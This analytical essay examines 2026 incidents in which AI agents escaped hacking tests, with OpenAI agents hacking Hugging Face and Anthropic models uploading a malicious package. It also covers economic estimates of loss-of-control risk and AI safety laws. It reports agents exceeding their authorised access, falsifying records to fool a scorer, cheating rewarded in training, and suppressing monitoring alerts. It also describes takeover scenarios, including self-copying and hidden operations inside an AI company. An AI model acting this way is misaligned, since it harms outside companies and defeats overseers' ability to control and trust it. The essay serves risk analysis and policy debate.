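Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. British government testers reported a further case that is not among these four.

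The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents differ mainly in what the models believed. Anthropic's models had been given a false account of where they were and kept believing it for too long, whereas OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their assignment. OpenAI's agents also got out on their own, while Anthropic's tests already had an open connection to the internet. The attacks would look much the same to the owner of a hacked computer, but the OpenAI case is better evidence that agents will knowingly exceed their instructions. The Anthropic cases show how easily a mistaken belief can lead to a real attack.

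OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and in the British case outside testers found similar behaviour. This is some reason to think that companies don't notice every incident themselves.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. The details vary a great deal, but it would be hard to blame all of these cases on one careless company.

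### The objection that the tests were badly built

However, the tests' isolation was faulty, and some experts think that explains most of what happened. In Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and calls the security "extremely lax". On this view, the incident shows that OpenAI should isolate its tests better, and talk of rogue AI only causes confusion.

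OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial models could cut the tendency to attack off-limits systems more than a hundredfold.

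These are good reasons not to expect an ordinary ChatGPT user to set off a similar attack. They are less reassuring about AI companies, which need to run their most capable models with few safeguards to test them. A hundredfold reduction could also still leave several attackers when there are tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Those seven might never have found one another, but a single agent found the first credentials that the others used against Hugging Face.

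The early timeline is another problem for this defence. The first notes came from an agent that needed a missing protein file for a training task, so hacking tests can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some models for cheating, and that cheating and unauthorised probing of their surroundings became more common as training went on. Misra may well be right that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. If so, the company trained them to do something it didn't want, and stronger containment would limit that problem but not fix it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers didn't intend) as of security.

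The agents got through the defences of Hugging Face, a technology company whose servers were not part of any test. The company had not agreed to take part and did not know the agents were coming.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which contradicts OpenAI's description of it as an outlier. The ten weeks of warnings support the narrower claim that OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of break-out, but it is less clear whether it could have foreseen 700 agents working together.

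According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

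That reply doesn't fit easily with the defence that the incident was an outlier. OpenAI could plausibly say that agents often misbehave but rarely on this scale, though the more common small incidents are, the more chances there are for a large one.

The money California is seeking from OpenAI would not measure how dangerous the agents were. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about what the outside investigators spent on AI services. A court could reach a far larger total by counting each person whom OpenAI misled, and California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders the state is seeking, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, may matter more than these sums.

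### From a cheap incident to a large risk

Airlines and regulators investigate near misses between aircraft, even though a near miss costs almost nothing, because the next one may end in a collision. POWER's *AI Agents* recommends that companies running critical infrastructure treat the recent AI break-outs the same way. The comparison is good, but aviation investigators can learn from many real crashes which near misses were truly close, and nobody has such data for AI catastrophes.

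Suppose that each incident in which a company loses control of its agents has the same small chance, *p*, of turning into a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* incidents is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Eighty harmless incidents in a row are good evidence only against values of *p*, the chance that a single incident causes a catastrophe, above about 3.7%. At that value, there would be a 5% chance that all 80 were harmless. If *p* is one in 10,000, the next 80 incidents carry a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. If it is one in 100, the chance is 55%. The harmless record is consistent with both values, and the financial losses so far would look the same in either case. So we can't conclude from low losses that such incidents are safe, or from the incidents themselves that a catastrophe is likely.

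Any estimate of *p* depends on what stopped this attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly because the agents had found little about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems and lost interest. Many agents also stopped running at about the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. A catastrophe would probably need agents with a goal that, unlike a high test score, kept giving them reasons to continue. A system told to make as much money as possible, for instance, might never reach a natural stopping point.

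The attack would also have had to outlast the agents that began it. There is some evidence that this can happen, since agents on 19 July used what earlier agents had left behind. But OpenAI still rebuilt its systems and locked the model away. People would have much more trouble removing an AI system that had copied itself to computers they didn't know about.

Hugging Face distributes AI models and software to many companies, so agents that tampered with these could have reached the companies that use them. One agent proposed a change to some of Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed before the change took effect. Spreading to other companies would be catastrophic only if the agents gained control of something that people can't easily do without, such as a power grid, or of the systems that AI companies use to monitor and train their models.

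Lastly, people would have to fail to stop them. Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, but they were doing little to hide from people. OpenAI took much longer to notice, and it might still not have noticed if the agents had been careful.

If each of these four conditions had a one in ten chance of holding in a given incident, independently of the others, all four would hold in one incident out of 10,000. But the conditions are not independent, because a more capable model would find it easier to persist, gain access and hide. If better models raised each chance to one in two, all four would hold in one incident out of 16. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree on all the facts about July can disagree enormously about the danger.

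Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a personal view of how the conditions might come together. In this scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They then bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the security systems that might expose them. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models until the agents effectively control it. By then, governments and armies may depend on its products. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover.

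This last remark is an impression of distance, not a probability. There is evidence only for the early part of the path. The July agents did cooperate in secret and take over some of OpenAI's research computers, but nothing suggests that they wanted to keep control of the company or recruit its future models. The later steps also give people many chances to notice. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer, and that future agents may leave no such obvious warning. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because a lack of further incidents would not be reassuring.

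### Amodei's swarm and Lee's freezers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the Hugging Face attack to argue that the AI industry should slow down, and committed Anthropic to the first of three steps, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). He warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*).

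According to Ortutay, Amodei put the potential damage from such a botnet in the billions of dollars and thought it could grow as AI became more powerful. Ten billion dollars is about 0.009% of world output, a tenth of the yearly increase in cyber costs that Cowen called modest. Either the botnet would be a fairly ordinary cyber disaster, or the dollar figure leaves out what frightens Amodei, that people might be unable to get the internet back.

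Many security specialists were unconvinced. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported experts' doubts that the scenario was feasible, and *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported others' view that companies could largely control AI agents with well-established security measures. Sean Lawson, who writes about the politics of cybersecurity, objects to such warnings in general. In *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), he argues that AI companies are doing what American officials have done for thirty years, which is to warn that a cyber catastrophe is coming and treat the fear itself as evidence. The long record of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt Amodei's dates, but it is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because nobody had agents like these for most of those thirty years. Amodei's prediction can be checked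 in September 2027, when his 12 months end.

Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times in November that the threat is less bad than people want to imagine, but "worse than most people realise". The same article, *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), describes Lee as one of many professionals who think that AI leaders' talk of worst cases distracts from the attacks that states and criminals are already making with AI's help. Its examples of this year's attacks include the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and intrusions into American water utilities and European supermarket freezers.

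Lee's case is much stronger if harm is measured in money. The Binance theft alone cost more than all the known break-outs from AI tests are ever likely to cost. Some precautions would help against both ordinary crime and AI break-outs. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, where an ordinary criminal could also have found them.

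In June, OpenAI's staff had already traced the alert to their own agents. Stopping the test then would have required someone with the authority to halt an experiment that had so far cost the company almost nothing. Better security at a water utility would not have led OpenAI to make that decision.

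## Attempts to put a price on loss of control

When OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June, they had no estimate of what that decision might cost. The third argument against measuring harm in money is that no such estimate would make sense if people might permanently lose control of AI. A few researchers have tried to set a price anyway. Some estimated what a disaster would cost if it happened. Others asked what people would pay beforehand to make one less likely, which is much easier to answer sensibly.

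### Twelve scenarios

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts prices on the disasters themselves. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo still considered this its most comprehensive public work on the subject. Its researchers reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They kept the 12 that were detailed enough to price. Four of these end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic collapse and an email assistant that makes people anxious.

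The team wanted to rank scenarios by severity and persistence, and used economic impact as a proxy for both. Studies of blackouts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes have found that a disaster usually costs more when it affects more people or affects them more severely. A disaster that is harder to stop tends to last longer, and long blackouts and recessions cost more than short ones. Economic figures are also easy to find and compare. The team concedes that money may not be the perfect proxy, and suggests that later researchers could instead score the damage to each person's health or wellbeing.

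To separate serious events from minor ones, the team borrowed a threshold from the US government. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided that a cyberattack on data was a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The same assessment used only $100 million for earthquakes, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but Apollo chose the higher figure. Apollo Research uses it to define the lowest of three degrees:

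- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the national threshold and is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually do so. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in the four scenarios that end in extinction.

Even if the July attack on Hugging Face cost $100 million, it would count only as a deviation, which Apollo doesn't regard as loss of control. Apollo warns that small incidents may be early signs of larger ones, and that people may lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. But a threshold in dollars can't measure either problem until the damage occurs.

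### How Apollo reached its prices

The 12 prices range from a few billion dollars to more than $500 trillion. These are seven of them.

| Scenario | Method | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |
| A pandemic kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion |
| Decades of economic dislocation | The fall in world output at the start of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
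| An AI locks Americans out of hospital, bank and port systems | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| Blackouts in the US and the EU | 5% to 15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion |
| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | Medical costs for 2.74 million more people with anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year |
| An AI copies itself to other computers and steals money | The sum stolen | $3 billion |

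The blackout price is fairly convincing. The team multiplied the missing electricity by earlier estimates of what customers lose without it, between $10,000 and $15,000 per megawatt-hour. GovAI's figure for its modelled blackout, $143 per person per day, gives about $1 trillion if a tenth of the people in the US and the EU have no power for 90 days. The two methods agree to within a factor of about two, which is close enough for a government to conclude that such an event would be far more serious than a large data breach.

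Apollo prices the economic collapse at 15% of one year's world output, because output fell by about that much between 1929 and 1932. Apollo calls this extremely conservative, since the scenario involves decades of dislocation. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the cost would be $334 trillion, more than half of Apollo's price for extinction.

Extinction is much harder to price. Apollo's $543.5 trillion is the average of two estimates. The first is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost. The second is $600 trillion, from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. American regulators use about $10 million per life, 200 times as much. At that value, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost $82,000 trillion, about 150 times Apollo's figure. That is too high for the world as a whole, because people in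 poorer countries can't pay as much to avoid risks, but there is no obvious figure in between.

Total wealth is an odd measure of the cost of extinction because it includes houses, factories and shares but leaves out the people who own them. Apollo's price is less than five years of world output. If that price were right, a policy that halved world output for ten years would be slightly worse than human extinction.

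### The AI that steals $3 billion

Of the 12 scenarios, the one with the lowest estimated cost is closest to the loss of control that many AI researchers fear. In a story that Shah and colleagues published in 2022, an AI system waits until its overseers won't notice, then hacks into other computers and runs copies of itself there. The copies steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people to approve whatever changes the AI makes to software. People who try to stop the copies find their bank accounts empty and are harassed wherever they go online.

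Apollo read "billions" as about $3 billion and took that as the economic impact. By this estimate, the AI's escape does about half as much harm as a year of the anxious emails. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and removing the copies. It also leaves out whatever the AI does with the software it now controls, even though it stole the money to gain that control.

Persistence should have corrected this, since nobody in the story can stop the AI. But the published scenarios include little information about how long events last, so the team used the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. The scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line in Apollo's graph of the two measures, and a disaster can't score high on one and low on the other. Because the scale is logarithmic, the theft scores 64 out of 100 on both measures and extinction scores 100, although extinction costs about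 180,000 times as much.

A better price would include what the escape might lead to. If it had even a 1% chance of leading to extinction, the expected cost would rise by $5.4 trillion at Apollo's own price for extinction, about 1,800 times the sum stolen. Almost all of that price would depend on the 1%, which is an invented figure.

Apollo's method also can't fully test the claim that some harms have no sensible price. The team didn't price some of the other 28 scenarios because the uncertainty was too large, and those scenarios probably include the harms that are hardest to price.

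### What people would pay to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, doesn't need a price for extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the risk to each person alive today. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Using the value of life that regulators apply to road safety, the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output per head (about $85,000) to remove the risk entirely. Spread over ten to twenty years, that is roughly 6% to 12% of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Cowen asked people who worry about AI to state their fears as a share of GDP, as this calculation does.

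Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He admits that the comparison has many limitations, and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

Removing all of the risk may be impossible, so Jones built a model of how much to spend. People give up part of their output every year for a decade, and at the end either everyone dies or nobody does. Spending reduces the chance of extinction as follows:

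remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × (1 − e)^n

Here *n* is the total spent, measured in years of output, and *e* is the share of the avoidable risk that one year's output would remove. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and *e* is one half. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

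| Assumption | Best yearly spending in Jones's model |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He concludes more cautiously that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified. That would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to Gilson (2026), and Jones says it is far more than anyone spends now.

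However, the baseline result doesn't fit Jones's initial arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of output but values a life at 180 times a single year's consumption, without converting between the two. In effect, this makes a life worth about ten times as much as Jones intended.

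If the units matched, the first 1% of a year's output would buy safety worth only about 0.4% of a year's output, and the best amount to spend in the baseline would be nothing. The model's percentages are therefore probably much too high. The opening arithmetic doesn't have this problem, and it can be used to work out how much risk reduction would justify a given amount of spending. Spending 1% of US output for one year costs about $860 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least one in 11,600, or just under 0.01 percentage points.

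Whether $310 billion could do that depends on what the money buys, which nobody has measured. The baseline assumption is that it would achieve less than half as much. The first few billion dollars might do far more good than modelled if they paid for obvious precautions that companies have neglected. But there may not be enough good safety researchers to spend the money well. The value placed on a life does little to settle how effective the spending would be.

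### Why fear can lower the price

A higher risk of extinction doesn't always make people willing to pay more to prevent it, and those most certain of extinction may have the least financial reason to do so. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a higher risk makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may never arrive. In its framework, parents can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Suppose that other dangers give humanity a 5% chance of extinction every year. Humanity's chance of surviving 30 years is then only 21%, so protecting it from AI alone is worth much less than in a safer world.

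As Yglesias found with investment advice, the market is a poor guide to how worried people are about AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models how investors value companies. In the model, AI shares protect their owners against a future in which AI takes a large part of household income. If there is a 0.5% chance of this each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares trade at about 15.5 times their dividends, compared with 11 for other shares. A high risk of extinction lowers both prices and narrows the gap, because nobody would be alive to collect the dividends. A low price for AI shares could therefore mean either that investors think AI is overrated or that they think it might kill them.

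### Losses with no recovery

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania on how his profession should treat such risks. The text is the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Clark, in *Import AI 459*, welcomed it as an unusually detailed analysis of AI safety from a serving politician. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

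Leigh argues that extinction differs from other disasters in kind as well as in size. Economists often measure social welfare by adding up people's wellbeing over time, giving less weight to later years. Leigh multiplies each year's wellbeing by a survival term, *S*, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards:

welfare = expected sum over all years of (discount factor × wellbeing × S)

In a recession or a war, wellbeing falls and later recovers, while *S* stays at 1. Extinction sets *S* to 0 in every later year. The loss is everything that would have followed, so its size depends heavily on how much weight later years get. At a discount rate of 5%, one person today counts for more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now, a conclusion Leigh thinks few people would accept. At 1%, one person today counts for about 145 people living then. Leigh also points out that on some moral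 views, people who are never born lose nothing, in which case the discount rate matters much less.

The lecture relies largely on Jones for its figures, including the average of 8%, and offers no new price, so the problem with Jones's units affects Leigh's case too. His more original argument is about incentives. A company that builds a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, but most of the benefits of making it safe go to other countries and later generations. He therefore expects too little spending on safety even if everyone agrees on the price. Among other things, he wants governments to watch AI systems that help design their successors, and to track humanity's chances of survival as well as economic output.

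Philosophers use a broader category, existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines it as an event that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An event could meet either definition even if everyone survived, for example if AI systems permanently took control but kept people fed and entertained.

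Neither Apollo nor Jones has a good price for an outcome in which humanity is permanently disempowered but nobody dies. Jones's method prices deaths, and world output might even be higher than before. Apollo included permanent disempowerment as a scenario but gave it the same price as extinction, because the scenario's author thought extinction was its most likely form.

Permanent loss of control is the strongest case for the claim that some harms have no sensible price. Courts award money for wrongful imprisonment, which the prisoner receives after release and is free to spend. But people who had permanently lost control of their future couldn't use compensation in that way. People could still pay beforehand to reduce the risk, as they do with the risk of death. Researchers could ask in a survey how much they would pay, though few respondents would have any experience to base an answer on.

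### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that rare disasters can make standard cost-benefit analysis fail, a result he called the dismal theorem. The result depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse, compared with how quickly they become more harmful.

Suppose that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whenever their consumption halves, a common assumption in economics that Jones also uses. After *k* halvings, the dollar is worth 4^k times its current value. Now suppose that each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds only 4/10 as much to the dollar's expected value as the one before it, so the total is finite, and in this example it is 6.

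If each further halving is instead a third as likely as the one before, it adds 4/3 as much to the total. The worst and least likely disasters then dominate the total, which grows without limit. Economists call this a fat tail. Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to set something aside for the worst case.

Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the sum finite, but the total then depends on the minimum chosen. If consumption can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, the total is 134. If it can fall to a millionth, the total is about 2,500. Nobody has data on either case. Weitzman took the result as a warning that estimates which ignore the tail may be far too confident, not as a reason to spend an infinite amount.

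William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the second condition held, society would pay any amount to avoid even a tiny risk of extinction, such as from an asteroid. People don't behave like this, since they accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road.

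Nordhaus seems right on this point. If people will accept a small risk of death for a modest sum of money, death isn't infinitely bad for them. Jones's model gives each life a large but finite value, so its totals stay finite even when everyone might die. But Nordhaus's reply only rules out an infinite price and doesn't establish which finite price is correct. A total that can be either 134 or 2,500 is little help to a government setting a budget.

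### How much depends on the probability

The price of a risk depends on the value of what people might lose and the chance of losing it. The next table combines three probabilities of extinction within ten years with Apollo's price for extinction and with the $10 million per life that American regulators use. It spreads each expected loss evenly over the ten years.

| Chance of extinction | Apollo's price, as a share of world output per year | $10 million per American life, as a share of US output per year |
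|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 5% | 118% |

The rise in cyber costs that Cowen called modest was about 0.09% of world output. At a 1% chance of extinction, even Apollo's low price gives a figure more than five times as large. At a 0.1% chance, the figure is about half as large as the rise in cyber costs. The bottom right figure is impossible, because nobody can pay more than their whole output every year. It comes from applying a value derived from small risks to a large one.

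Estimates of the probability of losing control vary at least as widely as the figures in the table. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The median among the LEAP panel's experts was 1% or less for a catastrophe by 2030, even though an event counts as a catastrophe if only a tenth of humanity dies. The surveys cover different periods, so some of the gap doesn't reflect disagreement.

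The probability is hard to estimate partly because it depends on several separate questions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work such as Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have any reason to. If half of such systems would find it more useful to trade with people than to kill them, the chance of extinction would halve, and so would the price. A forecaster who gives a single probability implicitly assumes some value for this fraction, though nobody knows the right one.

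Nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible events are unknown. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate the cost of a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the strength and direction of the wind.

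Describing a scenario step by step should work fairly well for pricing disasters such as blackouts, because underwriters know what electricity is worth and can compare the scenario with past outages. It could also reduce some fears, because a vague threat often looks less likely once someone has to describe each step. Carpenter and colleagues don't expect it to remove the uncertainty about events that nobody has imagined.

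Apollo's price for extinction is so large that almost any precaution can look worthwhile. If stopping OpenAI's test in June had cost $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 54 million would have justified the cost. If stopping it had lowered the chance by only one in 54 billion, the benefit would have been about $10,000, and no forecaster can tell those two probabilities apart.

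## Damage thresholds in laws and company safety rules

Lawmakers need rules that a company's lawyers can apply before forecasters can tell a chance of one in 54 million from one in 54 billion. Several have based their rules on a number of deaths and a monetary amount of damage. The best-known example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

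### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and it has to be a risk of great damage from a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The model must also contribute to that damage in one of three ways:

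- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a behaviour and a level of damage, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the escape could plausibly lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

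A billion dollars is a high threshold for a single cyberattack, even though it is only about 0.0009% of world output. Johansmeyer found about two dozen cyber events since 1998 that cost at least $800 million.

The threshold changed as the bill went through the legislature. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100 people, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The final law halved the number of people and refers only to property, "tangible or intangible". The new wording could matter in court, because much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost business and repairs, and it isn't clear that a factory's lost sales count as lost property.

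### A break-in that kills nobody

Suppose AI agents leave a test without permission, hack into another company and cause $100 million of damage without hurting anyone. That figure was the guess for the damage from the attack on Hugging Face, and it is probably high. Whether such an incident counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 depends on three things.

1. **The model.** The law covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later training. A smaller model falls outside it, however badly it behaves.
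2. **The behaviour.** Agents that hack a company without supervision have carried out a cyberattack, and these agents have also evaded their developer's control. This part of the definition is met.
3. **The damage.** Nobody has died, and the cost is a tenth of the threshold. This part is not met.

The break-in therefore does not count as a catastrophe, but it could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since the definition covers what might happen as well as what did. Large developers have to send a summary, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A careful company would presumably consider the break-in in its next assessment.

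The law has separate rules for reporting the break-in itself. Developers must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

| Critical safety incident | Further condition | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets at, changes or copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Death or bodily injury | No |
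| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm, most naturally read as harm above the thresholds | No |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Possibly |

The answer depends on the deception clause, the only one that can apply when there has been no harm. Some of the Hugging Face agents falsified records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring. OpenAI could also say that everything happened during a test, but the exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this test measured hacking.

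The remaining condition is about catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure an increase in that risk. Someone who agrees with Cotra that the July attack was more than halfway to a takeover would say it obviously showed an increased risk, while someone who blames badly built tests would say it showed very little. The developer makes the first judgement about whether to report.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's text could also be read to support the opposite conclusion. A later disclosure fits the law's deception clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI revealed that agents it was using internally could suppress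 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If these agents were doing ordinary work and used deception, the event would only have to meet the condition about catastrophic risk for a report to be mandatory.

The clauses can leave out serious incidents. A loss of control is reportable if it breaks one person's arm, but may not be if it gives agents command of a company's servers. A model that copied its own weights to a stranger's computer would not trigger the clause on weights unless somebody got hurt. The deception clause does not cover agents that hack openly, as Anthropic's models apparently did. There is good reason to treat concealment as worse, since people can't stop what they don't know about, but the difference may not matter to the company whose servers the agents enter.

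In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had a broader reporting rule. Its list of reportable incidents included "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The failure had to increase the risk of a critical harm, but it didn't have to involve injury or deception. OpenAI's agents defeated technical controls several times, so the July attack would have been much more likely to qualify under this rule. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original.

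### New York, Europe and the companies

Other rules draw the line between damage and behaviour in different places.

| Rule | Deaths or money | Behaviour or ability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Unsupervised crimes, evading control, deceiving the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's |
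| EU code of practice, 2025 | No fixed number | Large cyberattacks; people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Its 2023 version gave figures like OpenAI's | Ability to help make weapons, opportunity for sabotage, and ability to automate research |

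New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a list of incidents much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York, California and Illinois laws together as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but only if the incident is one they are required to report.

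The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would probably cover a break-in that causes little financial loss. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the code explicitly includes cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights. Companies have ten days to report deaths. The code sets no minimum cost, but somebody has to decide what "serious" means. It also lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the risks that companies must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover AI that helps criminals carry out many more small attacks, as well as AI that causes a single enormous attack.

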